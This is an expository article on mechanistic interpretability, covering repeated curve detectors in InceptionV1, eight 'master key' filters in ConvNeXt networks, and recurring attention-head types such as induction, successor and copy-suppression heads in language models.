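The gaps between the ten detectors suggested that the family was incomplete, or that researchers had missed some of its members. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the five early layers to look for features spread over several neurons. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles where no single neuron did.

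Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features, the combined feature weakened and the two separate ones grew, so the combined feature may be an artifact of the method. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples without measuring how common they are. But the examples suggest that counting neurons can miss copies, and that the family of curve detectors is more regular than it appears from the ten neurons.

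Researchers had grouped these neurons into families by eye. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search with a method that learns features that predict, from the activity for one image, the activity for 16 rotations of it and their mirror images. The method groups two features if rotating or reflecting one makes it resemble the other. The resulting clusters largely agreed with the families named by hand. The method also found that a line detector matches itself after half a turn, whereas a curve detector needs a full turn. These results are some evidence that the families are more than a convenient way of sorting neurons, though not independent evidence, since the method's training data already consist of rotated and reflected images.

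If there can always be another detector between two neighbours, ten may be an arbitrary number. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, report that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous manifold, a smooth shape within the space of possible activations. A simple case shows how this could work. Let θ be the angle of the curve in the image and θᵢ the preferred angle of detector i, and suppose that the detector's input is proportional to cos(θ − θᵢ). Then

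cos(θ − θᵢ) = cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ

As the curve's orientation θ changes, the point (cos θ, sin θ) moves around a circle, and these two numbers determine the input to every detector, however many there are. Real detectors respond to a narrower range of angles than a cosine curve would predict, so describing them requires further terms such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ. Fel and colleagues found additional components of this kind.

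On this account, a description should contain one curve feature with an angle and treat the ten neurons as readings of it. Fel and colleagues tested whether such grouped features save bits in DINOv3, a more recent vision model from Meta. All three of their methods described the model's activations more compactly than sparse autoencoders did, and a typical concept needed two to four dimensions. This is direct evidence that grouping related directions can shorten a description, although the result concerns activations rather than weights and comes from a different model.

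### How much of InceptionV1 the families cover

Olah's team surveyed all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network's total, and sorted them into groups such as "line" or "colour contrast". The groups cover the first layer best, where 85% of the filters fall into two groups, lines and contrasting colours, according to *Distill*, an article on the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. By the fifth layer there are more than a dozen groups, and many neurons fit none of them well. Some of these neurons seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

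These shares overstate how much the groups could shorten a description. The researchers who surveyed the neurons call some of their groups categories of convenience, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. A label such as "texture" doesn't specify any weights, so a group shortens the description only if its members share a template. Many such groups are small. The ten curve detectors, for example, make up 2% of the 480 neurons in their layer. Families can also be missing copies, and Olah and colleagues warn that treating an inexact family as exact could leave gaps in people's understanding of the network.

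Neurons that respond to several unrelated things could also hide repeated circuits in a network's weights. In a middle layer, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. It makes the weights harder to describe, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

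Rotated copies become less common towards the middle of the network, where horizontally flipped pairs replace them. This is probably because edges occur at every angle, while dogs in photographs are usually upright but can face left or right. Storing one template in place of n perfect copies saves at most (n − 1)/n of their weights, so the possible saving falls from 90% for a family of ten to 50% for a mirrored pair.

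*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) follows this trend through five layers beyond mixed3b. It reports features for left-facing animals and for right-facing animals, and a circuit in which both feed a detector for animal faces, so mirroring and unioning over cases still occur there. In later layers, the features respond to particular kinds of dog. These are only examples, but ImageNet has about a hundred dog breeds to tell apart. Breeds may share parts such as snouts and fur, but a description still has to state what distinguishes each one.

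## Eight spatial filters that stand in for thousands

The curve detectors and their rotated copies are a small part of InceptionV1. In a newer kind of image network, eight templates can replace thousands of 7×7 filters, from the first block to the last, and the network still classifies most photographs correctly.

### One filter per channel

An ordinary convolutional layer with C input channels, C output channels and filters k pixels wide has k²C² weights. A depthwise separable layer divides the work into two steps. The depthwise step applies one filter to each channel. The pointwise step then looks at one location at a time and computes each output channel as a weighted sum of the filtered channels, which mixes them. The two steps together have

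k²C + C²

weights. For 96 channels and 7×7 filters, this comes to 13,920 weights instead of 451,584.

The division also makes filters easier to compare. The template for a curve detector in InceptionV1 extends over many channels, whereas a depthwise filter is a single grid of 49 numbers. ConvNeXt V2, a family of image classifiers from 2023, uses depthwise filters throughout. Its Tiny version has 18 blocks with 96 to 768 channels each and one filter per channel, for a total of 6,624 filters.

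### From 6,624 filters to eight

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, collected 7×7 filters from publicly available trained networks, subtracted each filter's mean and scaled them all to the same length. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compressed each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstructed the filter from that number. They fed 50 evenly spaced numbers into the reconstructing half to produce 50 candidate filters.

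For each trained filter f and each candidate x, they calculated the scale a and shift b that bring ax + b closest to f. If the candidate has a mean of zero and a length of one, the solution is

a = ⟨x, f⟩ and b = mean of f

where ⟨x, f⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two grids and adds up the 49 products. The scale sets the strength of the pattern and can invert it, while the shift adds the same amount to every entry. Babaiee and colleagues replaced each trained filter with its closest fit and left the rest of the network unchanged.

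They shrank the set of candidates with a greedy search on the Tiny model, repeatedly dropping the candidate whose removal lowered accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates remained. They added close variants of those ten, searched again and stopped at eight, just before accuracy fell steeply. A search on the smaller Pico model produced a similar set. A greedy search can miss better combinations, so eight may not be the minimum.

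The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after the replacement, without any retraining. HorNet is a different family of depthwise separable networks.

| Network | Trained filters | Original | Eight selected filters | Ten evenly spaced candidates | Eight random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 23.4% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
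| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 79.3% | 1.4% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 81.2% | 3.0% | 0.12% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 0.96% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 70.5% | 1.0% |

The loss shrinks from 7.2 percentage points for Pico to 3.5 for Huge, even though Huge has 17 times as many filters to replace. The eight filters also work in HorNet, which was not used in the search.

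With eight random filters, the ConvNeXt models get about 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Random filters are a weak baseline, because a random grid of 49 numbers resembles hardly any trained filter, even after scaling and shifting. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a stricter baseline, since they come from the same autoencoder as the selected eight. Most of the ConvNeXt models do almost as badly with them, so accuracy depends heavily on which shapes are used.

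The eight filters still only approximate the originals. Tiny's error rate rises by over a third, from 17.0% to 23.3%. A description that kept the original accuracy would need corrections, and Babaiee and colleagues did not measure how many.

### Blurs, edges and sharpening

All eight filters resemble standard tools of image processing. Two measure how much a channel changes from left to right or from top to bottom. Four others make finer, off-centre comparisons between neighbouring pixels, one in each direction. One sharpens the channel by emphasising the centre over its surroundings. The last is a slight blur, with weights close to the bell-shaped Gaussian function

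g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ²

where x and y are distances from the centre and σ sets the width.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) replaces the eight grids with formulas. Each idealised filter is a Gaussian blur, alone or combined with differences between nearby pixels. The formulas come from scale-space theory, which derives such filters from general requirements on a vision system. In total, the formulas have 16 adjustable numbers, whereas the eight grids contain 392.

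When Lindeberg and colleagues put the idealised filters into Tiny without retraining, the best of six ways of fitting them gave 65.7% accuracy, 11 points lower than with the original eight. The irregularities that the formulas smooth away evidently affect the trained network's accuracy. The formulas are easier to understand than the grids, but they save only 376 numbers.

The network uses the eight shapes very unevenly. The blur is the closest match for 4,176 of Tiny's 6,624 filters, or 63%, and the sharpening filter for another 915. The idealised blur has a σ of about 0.6 pixels, so about half of its weight is on the central pixel. If the match is good, most of Tiny's spatial filters do little more than smooth their channel slightly.

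### A large saving on one per cent of the network

Tiny's 6,624 filters contain 6,624 × 49 = 324,576 weights. The shorter description uses 392 numbers for the eight templates and 13,248 for the filters' scales and shifts, or 13,640 in total. Each filter also needs a 3-bit label to identify which of the eight templates it uses. The labels add 19,872 bits, equivalent to about 1,240 numbers at 16 bits each. With the labels included, the description is about 95% shorter than the full list of weights.

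Corrections would reduce this saving but probably not eliminate it. If writing out a tenth of the filters in full were enough to restore the original accuracy, that would add about 32,000 numbers, and the description would still be about 85% shorter.

But Tiny has about 28.6 million parameters, and the spatial filters account for only 1.1% of them. Even if the filters took no space to describe, the other 98.9% would remain. The pointwise layers hold about 25.9 million weights, or 90% of all parameters. Each block has two pointwise layers, one that expands C channels to 4C and one that reduces them to C again, for a total of 8C² weights. The block's spatial filters have only 49C. The pointwise weights therefore outnumber the filter weights by 16 to 1 at 96 channels and by 125 to 1 at 768.

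The spatial filters make up a small share of the network, but replacing them with random ones reduces its accuracy to chance.

### Training around fixed filters

Babaiee and colleagues also trained new networks with the eight filters frozen, so training could adjust only a shift for each filter and the weights elsewhere. Tiny reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the frozen filters. An ordinary Tiny reached 82.5%, or 82.9% with extra pretraining in which it filled in hidden parts of images. HorNet Tiny was half a percentage point less accurate with the frozen filters than without them.

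On small datasets, the eight frozen filters did better than learned ones. With 3,680 training photographs of pets, Tiny scored 81.8% with the frozen filters and 65.4% when it learned its own. Filters copied from a network trained on ImageNet gave 80.1%. A few thousand photographs are apparently too few to learn good filters, and the eight frozen ones make up much of the difference.

Lindeberg and colleagues trained Tiny with their idealised filters and reached 82.5%, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary version. The large loss from swapping in the formulas nearly disappears when the other weights can adapt. However, they used a trained Tiny to choose the template for each position, and they started the other weights from a pretrained network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone could choose the layout without training a network first.

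Random filters also work well when they stay fixed and the rest of the network is trained, which is a more basic reason not to read much into these results. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, froze the spatial filters of several networks at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. Accuracy on ImageNet was only slightly lower than with full training. In another experiment, the gap closed as they added channels. When they instead froze the channel mixing and trained the filters, the networks did far worse.

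Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *Rethinking 1×1 Convolutions*, explain part of this with a simple identity. If several filters w₁ to wₙ act on the same channel x, and a pointwise layer adds up the results with weights c₁ to cₙ, then

c₁(w₁ ∗ x) + … + cₙ(wₙ ∗ x) = (c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ) ∗ x

where ∗ means sliding a filter across the channel. The right-hand side is a single new filter, so a network with enough random filters can build the ones it needs by learning the weights c. Gavrikov and Keuper tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Freezing random filters cost 1.6 to 1.9 points in networks with pointwise layers after the spatial ones, and at least 16 points in the others.

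The identity doesn't apply directly to ConvNeXt, because each channel has only one filter and no others to combine it with. But Cazenavette and colleagues found only a small loss in ConvMixer, which also has one filter per channel, so mixing different channels must be able to make up for much of what random filters lack.

Frozen random filters have a shorter description than the eight templates, since a program can regenerate all of them from one starting number. Gavrikov and Keuper also reused a single block of random numbers for the filters of every layer. This lowered accuracy by only 0.31% in the version with the most filters. Judged by accuracy, a network can do well with spatial filters that contain no learned information.

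Two findings suggest that the filters' shapes still matter during training. Cazenavette and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when every channel shared the same nine random filters, but they used 3×3 filters in a different architecture, so the comparison with the eight templates is loose. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) designed random filters with some of the statistical structure of trained ones. Networks that kept these filters untrained sometimes did better than networks that started from plain random filters and trained them.

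The success of random filters is consistent with the substitution test because the two experiments concern different networks. Freezing the filters before training produces a new network whose other weights adapt to those filters. The substitution test replaces the filters in a trained network, whose other weights have adapted to thousands of learned filters and stay fixed. Random filters then reduce accuracy to chance, while the eight templates keep most of it. Only the substitution test supports a claim about the filters an existing network has learned. Training around frozen filters shows that another network with simpler filters can do the same job, much as the hand-written game networks showed that a task has a short solution.

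### What the channels learn

Spatial filters also repeat in networks that are not depthwise separable. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, studied VGG-11, an older classifier with ordinary convolutions. For each layer, they calculated the eigenvectors of the filters' covariance. The leading eigenvectors are the patterns along which the filters vary most, and they were much the same in every layer except the first. They also stayed similar across three filter sizes and three sets of photographs.

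The patterns appeared again, slightly distorted, when Guth and Ménard gave every training photograph a random label. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them, so the patterns probably reflect the structure of photographs more than the categories. These patterns are a weaker kind of repetition than the eight templates, since mixing a few of them in different proportions can produce many different filters.

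Guth and Ménard then used only the five leading patterns and their negatives as spatial filters, kept these frozen, and trained the channel mixing. The network recovered most of its original performance, and they conclude that most of the learning takes place in the channels.

Comparing the mixing weights of two networks is harder, because the order of the channels is arbitrary. If φ(x) and φ′(x) are the activations of the two networks for an image x, Guth and Ménard looked for the rotation A that minimises the average of

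‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

and used it to align the weights before comparing their covariances. They set the scale so that a randomly rotated copy scores 0, and 1 is about the most that the limited number of neurons allows. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar mixing weights in the earlier layers, but the similarity faded with depth. Between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, it was only about 0.2. The mixing weights thus depend much more on the task than the spatial patterns do.

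These results come from comparing the same layer in different networks. Guth and Ménard write that they do not yet know whether channel mixing performs similar functions in different layers of one network. Such repetition could shorten the network's description.

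## Induction heads and other recurring kinds of attention head

Language models have clearer cases of one function repeated in several layers. Most contain multiple induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence by finding how it continued earlier in the text. Researchers have also named heads that count upwards, heads that suppress repeated words and other kinds. Each name could replace the weights of many heads in a description of the network, if heads with the same name are closely alike and do little else.

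### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices: Q, K, V and O. If xᵢ is the list of numbers in the residual stream for token i, the head scores the relevance of token j as

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ Qᵀ K xⱼ

leaving out a constant factor. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If Aᵢⱼ is the resulting weight on token j, the head adds

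output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

to the residual stream at token i. The sum runs over all the tokens up to and including i.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that an attention head's four weight matrices act only in pairs. The product QᵀK, called the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product OV, called the OV circuit, determines what effect a token has once the head attends to it. Researchers can therefore study the two circuits separately.

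Multiplying each circuit by the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. In a toy transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks, these tables describe each head completely. Together they encode rules such as making "mind" more likely when "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in". The head stores these rules in a compressed form, with one table linking "keep" to "in" and "at" and the other linking "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so a head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

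Elhage and colleagues think that no mystery remains about how such a model works, but that it contains far too much for a person to hold in mind, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect. Ten of the 12 heads in one of these models mainly copy. When they attend to a token, they make the model more likely to predict that token next. This short summary omits which tokens each head copies and when.

### The induction circuit on four tokens

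With a second layer, heads can combine to implement a more general rule. Given the text "Ada Byron met Ada", with each word as one token, an induction circuit uses two heads in different layers to predict that "Byron" comes next. The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Matches the current token, "Ada"? |
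|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing | no |
| 2 | Byron | "preceded by Ada" | yes |
| 3 | met | "preceded by Byron" | no |
| 4 | Ada | "preceded by met" | no |

The later head is the induction head. At position 4, it compares the current token with the information that the previous-token head added at each position. Only position 2 matches, so "Byron" gets the highest score. If that score is 5 and the other three are 0, "Byron" receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98% of the attention. The OV circuit then copies "Byron" to position 4 in a form that raises its logit, the number the model converts into a probability for the next token.

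If O′ and V′ are the matrices of the previous-token head, the part of the score that does the matching is

xᵢᵀ Qᵀ K O′ V′ xⱼ₋₁

This expression compares token i with the token before j. A head in a one-layer model can't make that comparison, because its score depends only on tokens i and j. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of a two-layer model and found that the matching and copying matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that map tokens to themselves. The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so they do not depend on memorized common phrases.

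The induction rule shortens a description of the head's behaviour much more than a description of its weights. The rule takes one sentence to state, whereas a table of every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 65,536 would have over four billion entries, but the network doesn't store that table. In a model with 768 numbers per token and 64 dimensions per head, each head has four matrices with a total of 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights. Each matrix reads from or writes to only 64 directions in the residual stream, and specifying them takes 49,152 numbers. An ideal rule for matching and copying might determine some of the four sets of directions from the others, but it could not supply all four.

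Two heads can also follow the rule through different mechanisms. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the position of the previous "Ada" and copies it forward, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A library of repeated parts would need a separate template for each mechanism.

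### Evidence from 34 transformers

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in larger models by testing how heads behave on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th.

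"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 transformers, including small ones with one to six layers and a series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. It measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is late in a text than early on. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed over the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as it does early on. One-layer models formed no induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

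The shared timing is only correlational evidence, since other combinations of heads might form in the same period. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match the previous token without help from another head. In the modified models, the vector kⱼ = K xⱼ, which the head compares with the current token, becomes

s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment covered only those two sizes. Defenders of the recipe claim can cite this result, because a small change to the recipe altered which parts formed and when.

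Ablations provide the strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In small models with MLP blocks, ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models, so their case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rests on correlations, individual examples and the similarity between small and large models.

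One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model helps to translate between English, French and German. It looks back at an earlier translation of the sentence and attends to the word that should come next. Another matches lines that follow hidden templates, such as a month followed by an animal. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that follow the same template, so at "January bird" it attends more to "April fish" than to "grey bird". Both heads pass the test on random tokens, although the translation head copies weakly, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally.

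In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced how this looser matching works in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would. Induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers match words related in other ways, such as translations, opposites or family relationships.

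All these heads therefore fit one template: find a match, move one token forward and copy. But the template does not specify what counts as a match, and most of the complexity in the looser heads lies in determining that. In this respect, induction is more like "unioning over cases" in InceptionV1 than like a rotated curve detector, because the heads share a layout but need not share weights.

### Learning a task from examples

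"In-context learning" also has a narrower meaning, a model's ability to perform a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that this ability depends mainly on a different kind of head, the function vector head, which produces a compact representation of the task. To score a head, researchers average its output over many prompts for one task, then insert that average while the model processes a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. The score is how much this increases the model's preference for the right answer.

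Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also tends to remove heads that carry function vectors. To separate the effects, they removed heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other, and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

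In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads lowered it substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads help a model use earlier text, but they explain little of how larger models learn a task from examples.

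In the Pythia models, a family of open language models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads behave like induction heads at first and lose that behaviour later. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

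A description of function vector heads would be longer than the induction rule, because it would need a vector for each task as well as the mechanism that uses the vectors. These results also don't show how common either kind of head is, because the researchers chose the 2% cutoff, which selects about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) applies the same cutoff within each layer.

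### Heads that count upwards

A successor head makes the next item in an ordered sequence more likely, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and works on numbers, months and letters as well as days. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. They tested heads on eight sequences, including digits, number words and days of the week. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, its OV circuit raised the successor's logit above that of every other token in the sequence.

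One mechanism can handle many sequences because the model represents a token's position in a sequence separately from which sequence it belongs to. "February" is roughly the sum of a vector for "second" and a vector for "month". Apart from the numerals, the test set has 94 tokens in 7 sequences, the longest of which is the 26-letter alphabet. If the sums were exact, 26 position vectors and 7 sequence vectors could replace 94 separate vectors. When Gould and colleagues recombined positions and sequences, they could identify the right token for every held-out pair. But when they passed the recombined vectors through the successor head, it didn't always produce the next item, so the sums leave out something that the head uses.

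Ten features also represent a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32", "second" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 makes the head produce "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They often failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in a way that the ten features do not capture. The edits did not work for days or letters. A description of the head based on last digits would therefore need many corrections.

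Successor heads do more than count. Gould and colleagues measured how much the successor head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reduced the loss on 128 random passages of ordinary text. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction. The head also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and predicts numbers larger than the ones it attends to. Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these categories.

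### One head explained to 77%

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero) has an unusually complete description. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that it mainly prevents the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

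They measured how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains by deleting the rest of its output. At each position, they kept the contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From those contributions, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D(kept) / D(removed)

where each D is the average divergence between the model's original predictions and its altered ones. D(kept) is the divergence with only copy suppression left, and D(removed) is the divergence when the head's direct effect is replaced by its average. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect across a large sample of web text. Restricting which tokens the head could use preserved 95.2%, and restricting what it could do with them preserved 81.1%.

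This is high coverage for a single head, and it applies to ordinary text rather than one narrow task. But the test filters the real head's output and keeps the strengths that its weights compute. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain exactly when suppression occurs or how strong it is, so someone with only the written description could not reproduce the 76.9%.

Copy suppression can also make ablation understate a head's importance. GPT-2 Small can complete sentences like "After Ann and Bob sat down, Ann passed the salt to", a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced to a set of heads that work together. When researchers remove the heads that copy "Bob" into the answer, later heads make up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this repair to two heads that suppress copying, which have less to suppress once the copying heads are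 gone.

### Heads with several jobs

Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small appear to do several jobs, and such heads need several descriptions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of features on the output of each attention layer. For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected the ten features that depended most on it. They recognised known types, such as induction, successor and previous-token heads, and found new ones, including a head that copies prepositions. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs.

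That estimate depends on human judgement about which features belong together. Ten features is also a small sample, so some of the 14 heads may have other functions that the researchers did not see. For head 10.2, they confirmed the result without the dictionary. This head copies digits from earlier in a text and helps complete web addresses, and removing it harmed both abilities more than removing any other head in its layer.

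Kissane and colleagues also looked at why models have several induction heads that seem to duplicate each other. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small differ in how many matching tokens they need. Head 5.5 puts about 70% of its attention on the expected token when only one token matches. Head 5.1 puts less than 30% there, but more than 70% when two or more tokens in a row match. In real text with longer matches, replacing the second matching token cut head 5.1's score from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. One template could describe this difference by including the number of matching tokens, as a curve detector's template includes an angle.

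Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three separate things. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Their evidence suggested that it links the tokens of all years from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, an exception that a short description can easily miss.

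Another of the model's heads may have a single job that is hard to put into words. It selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but it is also active in dialogues and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues suspect that it always copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they don't have a description precise enough to test. If they are right, a researcher who listed only the head's separate uses would wrongly conclude that it does several unrelated things. Some of the heads that Kissane and colleagues counted as having several jobs could also have just one.

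Tests on invented sentences can make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, one head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. But in ordinary text, many of the examples that activated this head most did not clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

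Luger and colleagues would like to split heads into smaller units with one job each, but they don't think current methods do this well. Many methods represent each feature of a head's output as a single direction, which breaks a general rule into many special cases. Kissane and colleagues, for example, found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular next token, such as "board". Replacing one rule with hundreds of features makes the description longer, even if each feature is easy to understand.

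### The share of a model that named heads cover

The share of heads that fit a named type depends on how broad the types are. "Copying" covers 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model, but the label is too broad to tell us much about any of them. If one description has to fit the whole head, at most 14 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small (about 10%) qualify, and some of those 14 do not belong to a recurring type.

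Even if every attention head fitted a template, the templates would leave most of the network's weights undescribed. If the residual stream has d numbers per token, the heads in a standard transformer layer have 4d² weights in total. The MLP block usually has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, for a total of 8d². The MLP blocks, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, therefore account for two thirds of the weights in the layers.

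GPT-2 Small's layers have about 85 million weights, including 28 million in attention heads. The 14 heads that may have a single job hold about 2.8 million, or 3.2% of the total. If templates removed 90% of those weights from a description of the layers, the description would be only 2.9% shorter. Removing 90% of the weights in all 144 heads would shorten it by 30%, but no study has shown that heads repeat closely enough for this.

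The share researchers can explain through attention alone is smaller than a third, as Elhage and colleagues note, because many heads depend on the MLP blocks. The analyses of successor heads and copy suppression both pass each token through the first MLP block before testing the head. A template for either kind of head would therefore have to include part of that block or treat its output as given.

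## Whether different tasks use the same parts of a language model

A network can also reuse the same part for many tasks. This can shorten an explanation of what the network does, because a part explained for one task need not be explained again for the next. It does not shorten a list of the network's weights, because the network stores the part only once. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the pessimistic alternative, in which a model handles every task in its own way and researchers with a circuit for each task would be no better off than with the full model.

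Shared parts shorten an explanation of the model only if each part does the same identifiable job wherever the model uses it, like a function in a software library. Every program a computer runs depends on the power supply, but knowing this doesn't explain how any of the programs work.

### Patching and attribution

Researchers usually find a circuit by comparing two prompts that differ in one detail. "After Ann and Bob sat down, Ann passed the salt to" should end with "Bob". If Bob passes the salt instead, the answer is "Ann". In activation patching, researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace one attention head's output with its output on the second. If this makes "Ann" more likely relative to "Bob", the head carries information that affects the answer. Path patching refines this method by letting the change reach only one chosen later component, which shows which heads affect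 each other directly. Researchers can then trace the circuit backwards from the answer, step by step.

Patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together from gradients. If a component has activation a(x) on the original prompt and a(x′) on the altered one, and L is the log-probability of the right answer, then

score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how fast L changes as the activation changes. The estimate fails if the gradient is near zero at the original prompt but a larger change in the activation would affect L. A method called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Researchers keep the components with the highest scores and call them the circuit, so the circuit's size depends on the cutoff they choose.

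### Using one circuit to repair another

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. One was the name task above. In the other, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word, including induction heads, and end with "mover" heads that copy a word into the answer, but they differ in the middle. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, leaving the other name as the answer. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads steer the mover heads towards the object in the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at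 random.

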